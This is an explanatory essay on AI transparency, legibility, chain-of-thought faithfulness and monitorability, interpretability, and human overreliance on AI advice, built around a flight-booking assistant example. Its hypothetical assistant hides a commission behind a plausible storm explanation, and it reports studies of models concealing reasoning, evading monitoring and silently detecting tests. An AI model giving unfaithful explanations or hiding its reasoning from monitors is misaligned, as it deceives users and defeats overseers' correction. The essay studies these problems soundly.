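Transparency about how developers made a system includes where the training data came from, who labelled it and what the system learned to predict. It can expose mistakes that no explanation of a single decision would. Shen and colleagues mention healthcare algorithms that predicted the cost of patients' care without bias. The mistake was choosing to predict cost as a measure of how ill patients were, since minority patients had less access to care and so their care cost less. Even a perfect explanation of one patient's predicted cost would not have revealed this.

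A machine's behaviour is legible if someone watching can quickly and confidently work out the machine's goal. If the assistant opens the page for changing flights while Clara is looking at the screen, she can see what it is about to do without being told.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) found from 3,555 papers that researchers in AI ethics and AI safety both worry about transparency. About 95 per cent of the papers didn't engage with the tensions between the two fields, which may be one reason the vocabulary is so muddled.

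### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is plausible if it convinces the person who receives it. It is faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction", a definition that *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) takes from Jacovi and Goldberg.

An explanation can be plausible but unfaithful. Suppose the assistant picks the earlier flight because the airline pays its developer a commission, but tells Clara that the flight will get her home before a storm. The storm is real, and avoiding it is a good reason to fly early, so the explanation is plausible. But the assistant would have picked the same flight in fine weather, and a different one without the commission. Its explanation is unfaithful in both ways the 2026 paper warns about, because it includes a reason that played no part in the decision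 and leaves out one that did. An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. "I chose this flight because it was first in the list" sounds absurd, but it may accurately describe how the assistant chose.

Researchers can test Clara's explanation by changing the weather and seeing whether the recommendation changes. *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a general version of this test, in which researchers alter the factor given as decisive in the model's stated reasoning and check whether the model then behaves as that reasoning implies.

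Ordinary RLHF has no such check. A rater who reads the story about the storm can judge only whether it is convincing, so training on ratings rewards plausible explanations, even unfaithful ones.

### What explanations could add to an assistance game

An explanation can show people what a machine has concluded about them. The machine that watched the smoker for a year became more and more certain that she valued smoking above abstaining. If it had shown her this estimate, she could have rejected it immediately. The machine would still have to make the mild assumption that she mostly means what she says, but her answer would address its exact error.

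Explanations could also let people correct mistakes that a machine can't find by learning. If Clara's assistant told her that it was weighing price, travel time and comfort, she could point out that it had overlooked her concern about carbon emissions. This is probably the best argument for explanation within Russell's framework, because the case for deference is weakest when the machine's model omits something the person cares about.

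An explanation could also help people decide better whether to stop a machine. In the off-switch example, an assistant that expected Clara to err 35 per cent of the time did better by rebooking without asking, because acting yielded 4 and deferring to her only 3.5. If a good explanation of the flight cuts her error rate to 10 per cent, deferring yields 6. Helping Clara understand the choice therefore gives the assistant a stronger incentive to leave it to her.

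A persuasive but unfaithful explanation does the reverse. When Clara wrongly rejects 10 per cent of good changes and wrongly approves 10 per cent of bad ones, deferring to her gains 3 × 0.9 − 7 × 0.1 = 2 compared with acting at once. If the story about the storm is so convincing that she approves every good change and 80 per cent of the bad ones, the gain falls to 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. Her veto has then lost most of its value, even though the assistant still asks her permission and she no longer turns down flights she would like.

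### Russell's own account

Explanation plays only a small part in Russell's account, and the uses above are extensions of it. In *If We Succeed*, the information that matters flows from people to machines, and Russell gives explanations from machines to people no separate role. His argument for deference requires the machine to have a good model of the person, but not the other way around.

In the essay, he raised transparency only as one of six considerations behind his forecast that AI would move back from end-to-end deep learning. He expected systems built from "modular, semantically well-defined representations", or separate parts whose contents have definite meanings, with deep learning connecting them to raw data such as camera images. His example was Waymo's self-driving cars. Most of his reasons concerned performance, such as deep learning's fragility and the value of prior knowledge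 in learning from few examples. But he also saw an advantage in being able to analyse a system as having knowledge and reasoning with it. He added that people needn't write such representations by hand, because a system could learn them from data, much as scientists have done.

In a system of this kind, an engineer could look up what the machine believed Clara wanted. The leading systems of 2026 are large language models, which have no such entry, but their parts can still be interpreted to some extent. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) builds on an argument that individual neurons, the basic units of a network, are easier to interpret than researchers had assumed. In its tests on models with public weights, selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on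 labelled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that further training had hidden in a model.

This gives some support to Russell's view that readable representations can come from data. But researchers have to work out what the neurons mean after training, and the model stores its facts across many of them, which is far from the modular design he expected. About six years of his decade remain, and so far the field has mostly tried to interpret deep learning systems rather than replace them.

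### Motion that reveals a goal

Robots can show what they are doing without words. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two qualities that engineers had tended to treat as the same. Motion is predictable if it matches what someone who already knows the goal would expect, and legible if someone who doesn't know the goal can infer it early.

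Suppose a robot arm at S is reaching for one of two cups, and has got as far as Q. Dragan and colleagues model a watcher who assumes that the robot moves efficiently, and who therefore gives each possible goal G the probability

P(G | path from S to Q) ∝ P(G) · exp(−C(S→Q) − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S)).

Here C(S→Q) is the cost of the path so far, V_G(Q) is the lowest cost of getting from Q to the goal, and V_G(S) is the lowest cost of getting there from the start. A goal is likely if the path so far would not be much of a detour on the way to it. The legibility of a whole path ξ that takes time T is then

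∫ P(G* | ξ up to time t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt,

where G* is the true goal. The weight f(t) = T − t counts early moments more, so a path scores well if the watcher guesses correctly near the beginning.

To put illustrative numbers on this, let both cups be 10 units from the start, let cost be distance, and suppose the robot wants the left cup. If it moves 3 units straight towards that cup, it has 7 units left to go, and the right cup is 7.4 units away. With equal starting probabilities, the watcher gives the left cup a probability of

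exp(−7) / (exp(−7) + exp(−7.4)) ≈ 0.60.

If the robot instead swings out to the left for the first 3 units, the left cup is 7.6 units away and the right one 8.8. The probability that it is reaching for the left cup rises to about 0.77, even though the robot has made less progress. The whole path is 10.6 units long instead of 10. Someone who already knew the robot's target would find the swing odd. The model reflects this by scoring predictability as exp(−C), which is highest for the shortest path.

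Dragan and colleagues' experiments confirmed that the two qualities can conflict. However, exaggeration helps only up to a point. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) limits how far a robot may depart from the expected path. In studies with novice users, legibility rose within that limit, but beyond it the motion became confusing and people grew less confident that they knew what the robot intended.

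The builder in Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's block game did something similar when they put a block on top to remove any ambiguity for the robot. In legible motion, the robot gives the signal and the person has to interpret it. But the exaggerated reach shows only which cup the robot is after, not how it would trade off speed against the risk of knocking something over.

### Examples that reveal an objective

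In *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) tried to reveal these trade-offs in a simulated self-driving car. The car's reward function is a weighted sum of features, such as efficiency and distance from other cars. A passenger who roughly knows the weights θ can anticipate what the car will do on a road new to both.

The method turns inverse reinforcement learning round, so that the person infers the machine's reward function. After watching the car's best paths ξ₁ to ξₙ in n situations, the passenger's belief is

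P(θ | ξ₁, …, ξₙ) ∝ P(θ) · P(ξ₁ | θ) · … · P(ξₙ | θ).

From a collection of possible situations, the car picks the one that would most increase the probability the passenger assigns to the true weights. It repeats this to choose up to ten situations. An empty road is a poor choice, because cautious and aggressive cars both stay in their lane at the speed limit. A merge with another car in the way is much better, since an aggressive car speeds up and cuts in while a cautious one brakes and merges behind.

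The car has to predict how people learn from what they see. An exact reasoner would discard any weights for which the observed path wasn't the very best one, but people can't judge paths that precisely. Huang and colleagues therefore tried models in which the passenger treats similar paths as hard to tell apart. In one version,

P(ξ | θ) ∝ exp(−λd),

where d is the distance between the observed path and the best path for θ, and λ says how sharply the passenger distinguishes them. They measured distance by the reward the paths earn, by their physical positions, or by whether they follow the same strategy, such as merging in front or behind.

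Suppose the passenger thinks the car is equally likely to be cautious or aggressive, and then sees it brake and merge behind. If λd is 0 for a cautious car and 2 for an aggressive one, the passenger's probability that the car is cautious rises to 1 / (1 + exp(−2)) ≈ 0.88. A second, equally clear example would raise it to 0.98. A car that assumed the passenger reasoned exactly would stop giving examples after the first, since it would expect the passenger to be certain already.

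In a user study, Huang and colleagues showed people the examples each model had chosen and tested whether they could anticipate the car's behaviour in new situations. One approximate model did significantly better than exact inference, while the others did about as well as exact inference. People also learned more when the examples covered every strategy the car might use. Someone who has seen the car cut in several times still needs to see it brake. The best results came from combining an approximate model with examples of every strategy.

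So a machine that explains its objective needs a good model of human reasoning, just as a machine that learns from people does. Most of the candidate models in this study brought no improvement, which suggests that allowing for human limits helps only if the model describes them well. The experiment also had a major advantage over real assistants, because the researchers knew the car's true weights and assumed that people knew which features mattered.

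Later work connects such displays with correction. As their titles indicate, *Here's What I've Learned* (2021) is about questions that reveal what a robot has learned of a person's reward function, and *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) is about using targeted explanations to recover when a robot has learned the wrong reward function.

### Whether a language model's stated reasoning is faithful

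Language models have no list of weights to communicate, but many write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, known as a chain of thought, appears to explain the answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends reading it for signs that a model intends to misbehave. The paper also warns that this method misses some misbehaviour and that developers could lose it through their training choices.

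In a common test of faithfulness, researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint in the prompt that points to one option. If the model switches to that option and its reasoning doesn't mention the hint, the reasoning has left out a cause of the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites studies from 2023 and 2025 in which models frequently switched without mentioning the hint. According to the survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026), models often invent a derivation for the hinted answer, and reordering the options can have a similar effect. Models also sometimes make an error in the written steps but still reach the right answer because they corrected the error without writing down the correction.

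Other tests interfere with the reasoning. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes experiments that removed the reasoning, inserted mistakes into it, paraphrased it or replaced it with meaningless filler. If an answer depends on the written steps, it should stay the same when they are paraphrased but change when they are removed. If the answer stays the same with filler, the model probably didn't need the written reasoning. That doesn't prove the reasoning false, but nobody can rely on it to show how the model reached the answer.

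The results vary with the model and the task. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports an earlier test in which models trained to reason at length were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, but that test used only one set of questions and one kind of hint, in which the user favours an answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites two studies from 2025 which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model can't do the task without it. It also cites work from 2026 in which models settled on an answer long before they stopped writing.

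If models are most faithful when they have to write things down, their written reasoning should become less informative as they learn to do more without it. This now seems to be happening. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that newer models solve harder problems without visible reasoning and, when instructed, have more control over what their reasoning shows. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

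Researchers at OpenAI expect the trend to continue. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that models that predict text better can also do more without written reasoning, and that reinforcement learning can increase models' control over what they write. The researchers call these imperfect measures of monitorability, but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

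Training might also have the opposite effect. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) reward a model for reasoning that carries information about its output. This improved monitoring in three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made less useful, and made unsafe answers easier to predict in models they hadn't altered. The result is promising, but reasoning can predict an answer without giving the real reasons for it. For example, the story about the storm would correctly lead Clara to expect an earlier flight.

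### Looking inside the model

If a model's written reasoning leaves things out, researchers can look for them in its internal activity. For years, interpretability research mainly aimed to work out the complete mechanism of a network. Two leading teams have now moved away from that goal. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on making AI go well.

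A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 18 months. One reason is that more of a model's thinking now does not appear in its written reasoning, which Lindsey argues makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and use tools that inspect a model's internal activity directly. Another is that Claude and other systems have misbehaved in serious ways, and investigators need to know what led them to do it.

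Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) present one such tool in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They train two copies of a language model together. One copy receives a list of numbers recording the original model's internal state at some point and describes that state in words. The other tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. Both are rewarded for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to preserve information about the internal state.

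This training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being faithful, or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues still found that the descriptions became more informative during training, and they checked their main findings with other methods. When they audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The tool can also reveal what a model has inferred about a user, such as their occupation. Clara would need much more than this to correct her assistant, because a belief about her job reveals little about which flights the assistant thinks she would want, or whether it is choosing them for her benefit.

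## Whether explanations help people judge AI advice

An explanation can describe a system's reasoning faithfully without helping anyone decide whether to take its advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) therefore treats utility as a separate quality, defined as how far an explanation helps people achieve their goals. People usually want to accept advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Designers have hoped that explanations would help with both, since someone who can see a system's reasons should notice when they are bad.

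Most experiments have found that explanations help people judge AI advice less than hoped. Explanations often make people accept more advice, whether it is right or wrong, and they help most reliably when they make an answer easier to check.

### Measuring reliance

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, measure overreliance as the percentage of wrong AI suggestions that people accept. The matching measure of underreliance is the percentage of right suggestions that they reject. For Clara, these are a and r from the off-switch game.

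Suppose Clara's assistant makes 100 proposals, of which 80 are good for her and 20 are bad. This table shows how she might respond if the assistant gives no explanations, explanations that only make the proposals more persuasive, or explanations that help her tell good proposals from bad ones.

| | No explanations | Persuasive | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good proposals accepted (of 80) | 72 | 78 | 78 |
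| Bad proposals accepted (of 20) | 12 | 17 | 4 |
| Underreliance | 10% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Overreliance | 60% | 85% | 20% |
| Proposals judged correctly (of 100) | 80 | 81 | 94 |

The persuasive explanations slightly raise the number of proposals Clara judges correctly, because most are good and she now accepts nearly all of them. A researcher who measured only accuracy would conclude that the explanations had helped, even though Clara now approves 17 of the 20 bad proposals. If she approved everything, she would still judge 80 correctly, but her off switch would stop none of the bad proposals.

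In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) reviewed eight earlier studies of explanations and found that in all of them the AI did better alone than people did with its help. In one study, people identified fake reviews with 51 per cent accuracy alone and 75 per cent with help, while the AI alone reached 87 per cent. This is a problem for the research because people could have improved just by trusting the AI more.

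Counting how often people accept advice also overstates reliance, since they might have given the same answer anyway. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes two measures that avoid this by recording people's answers before they see the advice. The switch fraction is how often they then change to the AI's answer. The weight of advice, used for numerical estimates, is how far they move toward the AI's number. Someone who first guesses 100, receives advice of 200 and settles on 150 has moved halfway, so the weight is 0.5.

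### Experiments before chatbots

Bansal and colleagues tested explanations on tasks that people and the AI did about equally well, so that blindly accepting the AI's answers wouldn't be the best strategy. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer questions from the US law school admission test. People with AI help saw the AI's answer and its level of confidence. Some also saw an explanation, usually highlighting on the most influential words of a review or, for the law school questions, a short argument for the answer.

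On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time, and the AI was right 84 per cent of the time. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89 per cent, and those who also saw an explanation reached 88 per cent. Explanations didn't significantly improve overall accuracy on any of the tasks, even when experts chose what to highlight. Explanations tended to make people accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. On the book reviews, though, explanations improved people's accuracy by 5 per cent when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could easily see those mistakes for themselves.

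Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that explanations fail when checking them takes about as much effort as doing the task. They tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. Its explanation was a path drawn on the maze, and when the AI was wrong the path went through a wall.

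Showing the path made no clear difference to overreliance in mazes of 10 × 10 and 25 × 25 squares. In 50 × 50 mazes, which were hard to solve alone, it reduced overreliance and improved accuracy. Written directions, such as "left, up, right", were harder to follow, and people overrelied more with them than with the path. In another version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and people accepted none of the wrong answers, though only 15 people tried it. People also overrelied less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of 1 cent.

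Overreliance is therefore partly a choice about effort, and sometimes a reasonable one. Suppose that checking an answer always reveals a mistake, and that an undetected mistake is 20 times as bad as the effort of checking. Checking is then worthwhile if the AI is wrong more than one time in 20. If an explanation halves the effort, checking is worthwhile if the AI is wrong more than one time in 40. But as an AI improves, its explanations have to become easier to check to keep people checking. Someone who stops may be acting sensibly in their own interest, especially if another person would suffer from the mistake.

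The maze is an unusually favourable case because the path proves the answer. Highlighted words show what influenced an AI's assessment of a review, but they don't prove that the assessment is right. Even an explanation that is easy to check isn't enough if the system has the wrong aim. Clara could confirm that a storm was coming and still not learn that her assistant had picked the flight to earn a commission.

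Examples of similar cases may be more useful than highlights. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes two studies in which Chen and colleagues compared these two kinds of explanation. Only the examples improved overall performance in either study. In one study, people who saw highlights did worse on average than the control group.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. It compares groups using Hedges' g, roughly the number of standard deviations by which one group outperforms another. People with AI help did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Neither explanations nor showing the AI's confidence made a significant difference.

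Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered much more. When people were better, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). For example, one group of researchers used the same set-up for several tasks. In identifying birds, people were 81 per cent accurate, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were 55 per cent accurate, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust their own judgement.

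This is a problem for anyone who expects people to supervise systems that outperform them. However, a supervisor who slightly lowers average accuracy but prevents a rare disaster may still be well worth having, and few of these experiments included anything like a disaster.

### How biases affect the reading of an explanation

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, model biased judgement with a modified version of the rule for updating probabilities. Suppose someone has to predict whether a student will pass a course, using the student's record and an AI's prediction. The person's odds that the student will pass are

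E^α × A^β × I^γ.

Here E is how many times more likely the record is for a student who passes than for one who fails, A is the same ratio for the AI's output, and I is the person's initial odds. For a rational person, α, β and γ are all 1.

In anchoring, people stay too close to the AI's answer, so β is greater than 1. Suppose a person has no initial opinion (I = 1), and the student's record is four times as likely for a student who fails as for one who passes (E = 1/4). The AI predicts a pass, which it does three times as often for students who pass as for those who fail (A = 3). A rational person's odds of a pass are 1/4 × 3 = 0.75, so they should predict a fail. If β is 2, the odds become 1/4 × 3² = 2.25, and the person follows the AI.

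In confirmation bias, people give too much weight to what they already believe, so γ is greater than 1. Suppose another person starts with odds of 3 that the student will pass, but the record points mildly the other way (E = 1/2) and the AI predicts a fail (A = 1/3). The rational odds are 3 × 1/2 × 1/3 = 0.5. If γ is 2, the odds are instead 3² × 1/2 × 1/3 = 1.5, and the person rejects advice that should have changed their mind. Confirmation bias can therefore cause underreliance as well as overreliance.

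Both biases can affect how people read an AI's explanation of its answer. An anchored reader may stop at the first reason that makes the answer seem acceptable. Someone with a strong opinion may accept a weak explanation that supports it and look for faults in a good one that doesn't. An explanation can also lead people to count evidence twice. If the AI mentions the student's many absences, which are already in the record, a reader may treat them as a new reason to expect the student to fail.

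Automation bias is the tendency to accept an answer because a machine produced it, without checking it enough. Explanations can make this worse. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites evidence that people treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent, without evaluating the explanation's content. A more faithful explanation won't help people who ignore its content.

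Anchoring weakens when people have more time. Rastogi and colleagues trained 47 people to predict students' results and told them that the AI was 85 per cent accurate. In the test, they reversed some of the AI's correct predictions. People disagreed with these false predictions 48 per cent of the time when they had 10 seconds per student, and 67 per cent when they had 25 seconds. They disagreed with the other predictions only about 10 per cent of the time, however long they had, so the extra time didn't simply make them more contrary. The study was small, though, and given its margin of error, the effect could be very slight.

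### Studies with language models

Most of the systems in these experiments chose from a short list of answers. Language models, by contrast, can produce fluent arguments for their answers, and people can question the models. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports, in its summary of earlier research, that explanations can increase people's reliance on language models and that expressions of uncertainty can reduce it.

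In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to judge a language model's verdicts on eight claims, including one that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Everyone saw how certain the model was and could open the two documents behind its verdict. One group also saw reasons for the verdict, and another saw reasons for the model's certainty or uncertainty, such as a conflict between the documents. People then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

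| Explanation | Used correct verdicts | Used wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Reasons for its certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |

The differences between the groups were not significant. People in every group could tell right verdicts from wrong ones fairly well, and explanations did not clearly make them better at this or more gullible. They most often said they had based their decisions on the documents.

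Explanations did change how much people read. Without one, 83 per cent opened every document, compared with 55 to 57 per cent of those who had an explanation. Reading less saves effort if the explanation is a fair summary, but it could be dangerous if the explanation leaves out the passage that contradicts the verdict. Because everyone could read the documents, the experiment doesn't show how much worse people would have done without access to them. Also, choosing to do more research on a correct verdict is at most a minor mistake.

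The documents were probably so popular because they were already on the screen. Warren and colleagues point out that in earlier studies, where a model's answer came with links to its sources, people opened the links only 10 to 28 per cent of the time. In Shi and colleagues' study, raters saw a model's suggested answers with short reasons but had no separate evidence to check them against, and they became worse at questions the model got wrong.

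Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (*AutoAnalysis*, October 2026) updated their earlier review with 420 papers on generative AI. They used AI agents to find the papers and extract the results, and checked samples of the agents' work. The overall pattern was much the same as before. People with AI help did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35). Few experiments allowed the second comparison.

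This time, people gained more from AI help when the AI gave an explanation. That is the best recent evidence for explanations, but it doesn't show that they help people reject bad advice. Clara's persuasive explanations also improved her accuracy, because they made her trust an assistant that was usually right. Vaccaro and colleagues call the finding exploratory, since experiments with explanations may differ from the others in other ways. They also found better results by both of their comparisons when people and AI did different parts of a task, whereas explanations went with better results by only one.

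Much ordinary use of language models doesn't fit these measures. Someone who asks for help with a difficult letter might accept the model's argument, reject its tone and copy one of its sentences. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend tracking reliance over a whole conversation and measuring whether people achieve what they wanted. For personal advice, that may take weeks to find out. They argue that even a capable model may fail to be human-compatible if people rely on it beyond its abilities. They use the term more broadly than Russell does, but his approach also depends on people not approving everything a machine proposes.

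### Ways to reduce overreliance

#### Making people think first

Buçinca and colleagues tested cognitive forcing, which means designing a system so that people have to think before they accept its advice. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was lower. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time and explained its suggested replacements. Some people saw its advice immediately. Others had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing it.

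When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its advice from the start accepted its choice 64 per cent of the time. Forcing reduced this to 48 per cent, with no significant difference between the three designs. It also raised how often people found the right ingredient from 8 to 27 per cent. But even with forcing, bad advice left people much less accurate than those with no AI help, who found the right ingredient 49 per cent of the time.

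Across all the meals, forcing barely changed accuracy, which was 57 per cent with it and 56 per cent without. Vasconcelos and colleagues note that forcing also made people less willing to accept correct advice. It is therefore most attractive when wrongly accepting advice is much worse than wrongly rejecting it.

People found the forcing designs more complex, and when the AI was wrong, they tended to do better with designs they liked and trusted less. A company that chose its design by customer satisfaction might therefore choose one that encourages overreliance. With forcing, people who enjoy thinking hard found the best replacement for the AI's wrong suggestions 11 per cent of the time instead of 2 per cent, but the improvement for other people was too small to be statistically significant.

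#### Showing uncertainty

Showing users how confident the system is demands much less of them than an explanation does. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, it worked as well as any of the explanations. It also lets people spend more time on the predictions most likely to need it. Rastogi and colleagues gave people 25 seconds when the AI was unsure and 10 seconds when it was confident. Overall accuracy was about the same as with other ways of dividing the time, but people who also saw the AI's confidence were better at rejecting its wrong, low-confidence predictions.

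These benefits depend on accurate confidence figures, meaning that answers given with 70 per cent confidence are right about 70 per cent of the time. Bansal and colleagues had to correct their model's figures before showing them to anyone. Language models are a harder problem because they often sound certain when they are wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues trace this partly to raters' preference for confident answers. Users share this preference, which leads them to believe overconfident models.

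#### Giving evidence on both sides

Tim Miller has proposed "evaluative AI". As Warren and colleagues describe it, such a system would present the evidence for and against each possibility, without recommending one, and leave the decision to the person. For example, Clara's assistant might tell her that the earlier flight avoids a storm but would make her miss lunch with a friend, and she would have no recommendation to anchor on.

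Bansal and colleagues tested something close to Miller's idea, though people still saw a recommendation. When their AI was unsure about a review, it highlighted the best evidence for the opposite answer as well as for its own. People then agreed with these answers less often, but their overall accuracy didn't significantly improve. Doubting the AI's answer only helps if the person can find a better one.

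Evidence on both sides takes longer to read, and the system still selects which evidence to show. People can also misjudge that evidence. Some of Warren and colleagues' participants trusted documents more because they contained statistics, although nobody had told them where the figures came from.

#### Training people

Ibrahim and colleagues recommend teaching people what AI systems can and can't do, and giving them plain summaries of test results instead of technical scores. This respects users' freedom and adds little effort each time they use a system. However, Buçinca and colleagues cite studies of medical diagnosis in which interventions at the moment of decision, such as checklists and pauses, improved accuracy more than teaching doctors about common reasoning errors.

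#### The charge of paternalism

Anyone who makes users wait or answer first is deciding how they should think, supposedly for their own good. Users can reasonably object to this when they are the only ones affected. If Clara wants to accept her assistant's flights without a second look, she may have better uses for her time. The assistant could offer the delay as a setting, and she might choose it for expensive trips, just as the smoker makes plans against her future cravings.

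The complaint is much weaker when the mistakes harm someone other than the user. A hospital that makes doctors record a diagnosis before they see the AI's is protecting patients, as it does with other rules for doctors. Even then, it should be honest about the reason. In Buçinca and colleagues' waiting design, a message told people that the AI was processing the image, but the AI was simulated and had nothing to process. That may be acceptable in an experiment, but a company that did the same in a real product would be manipulating its users, even if it wanted them to judge the AI's advice more critically.

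### What the EU AI Act assumes

The European Union's AI Act puts some of these ideas into law. It applies special rules to high-risk systems, including many used in education, employment and essential public services. Grozdanovski and De Cooman (2025) explain in *Individual safeguards in the era of AI* that lawmakers responded to AI's opacity with two principles, transparency and human oversight. Article 14, on oversight, names automation bias, the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output" of a high-risk system. Articles 13 and 86 concern transparency and explanation.

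The experiments strongly support the law's concern about automation bias, but give much less support to the idea that well-informed people will overcome it. If an employer met its duty of oversight by warning staff about automation bias and showing them explanations, the research gives little reason to expect staff to catch many more of the system's mistakes. There is better support for giving people more time, showing them evidence they can easily check, and having them make a first judgement without the AI, though it comes mostly from online volunteers doing unfamiliar tasks. Experienced caseworkers might do better than these volunteers, or worse if they have stopped paying attention.

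Explanations can also be worth requiring so that people can challenge decisions. If a system rejects a man's benefit application because it has his income wrong, he can correct the error only if he learns that his income was the reason. None of these experiments tests whether explanations help people do this, so their disappointing results don't count against requiring explanations for this purpose.

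Grozdanovski and De Cooman point out that the Act protects people mainly through safety standards, which place the burden on companies and public authorities, and less through rights that individuals can claim. A provider could follow every rule and its system could still discriminate, so it matters whether anyone can tell if oversight is working. Shen and colleagues argue that a requirement nobody can check gives no effective protection. Human oversight could easily become such a requirement, because a person who approves everything without reading it leaves much the same record as one who reads every case and finds nothing wrong.

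An inspector could use the methods from these experiments to tell them apart. The inspector would slip some deliberately wrong recommendations into a caseworker's queue, as Rastogi and colleagues did with their student predictions, and count how many the caseworker accepts. The inspector would have to intercept those cases before they affected anyone. The test would also work only for mistakes the inspector could already recognise, such as a wrong income figure, and would reveal much less about decisions on which experts disagree.

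## What "provably beneficial" promises and how the framing has changed

Russell hoped to prove mathematically that a machine will do people good, which can't be proved by tests such as planting wrong recommendations to see whether a caseworker still checks them. His 2017 slides include the "desired theorem" that "the human is provably better off with the robot". Researchers would define a formal problem, assume that the machine solves it arbitrarily well, prove the theorem for that problem, and then gradually make the problem more realistic. He wanted safety to become part of what AI means, as it is in civil engineering, where nobody needs to say "I design bridges that don't fall down".

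Five years later, in *If We Succeed*, Russell reports a more modest result. Under certain assumptions about the machine's prior, a machine that solves an assistance game has "nonnegative value to humans". This means that humans are no worse off with the machine, whereas the earlier claim was that they would be "better off". "Provably" means that this conclusion follows mathematically from the assumptions. The proof is no evidence that the assumptions are true of any particular machine.

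### What the theorem establishes

The basic argument is short. Let V₀(θ) be what a person with goal θ would achieve if the machine did nothing. Doing nothing is one of the machine's options, so the best pair of policies must do at least as well on average:

max E[V(π_H, π_R; θ)] ≥ E[V₀(θ)].

Here V is what the person achieves with the machine's help, the maximum is over all pairs of policies, and both averages use the machine's prior. The prior must therefore give some probability to the goals people actually have (its support) and must not be systematically wrong about how common those goals are (its bias).

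Suppose a machine has to decide whether to order a weekly box of ingredients for a household and, to keep the arithmetic simple, can't ask. The box is worth 2 to people who like cooking and −5 to people who don't. If the machine believes that 90 per cent of households like cooking, the expected value of ordering is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 5 = 1.3, so it orders. If it is right, households gain on average, though one in ten is worse off by 5. If only 60 per cent actually like cooking, the average value is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 5 = −0.8, and households would on average be better off without the machine, even though its reasoning is the same.

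So even with a perfect prior, the theorem guarantees good results only on average, not for every household. In the same essay, Russell lists two related results about machines with little information about human preferences. They generally avoid changing things of unknown value, and even with no information about someone's preferences, they will still take actions that give that person more options. A cleaning robot of this kind would leave a pile of papers alone if it couldn't tell whether they were rubbish or a manuscript, but it might clear a blocked doorway.

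### Can anyone check the assumptions?

To apply the theorem to a real machine, someone would have to check the conditions on the prior and several other assumptions in the argument.

| Assumption | Can anyone check it in a real system? |
|---|---|
| The machine considers the goal the person really has | Partly. Orders that its model can't explain suggest a missing goal, but no test can show that nothing is missing |
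| The prior matches how common each goal is | Partly, by comparing its predictions with people's later choices, if those choices reflect their goals |
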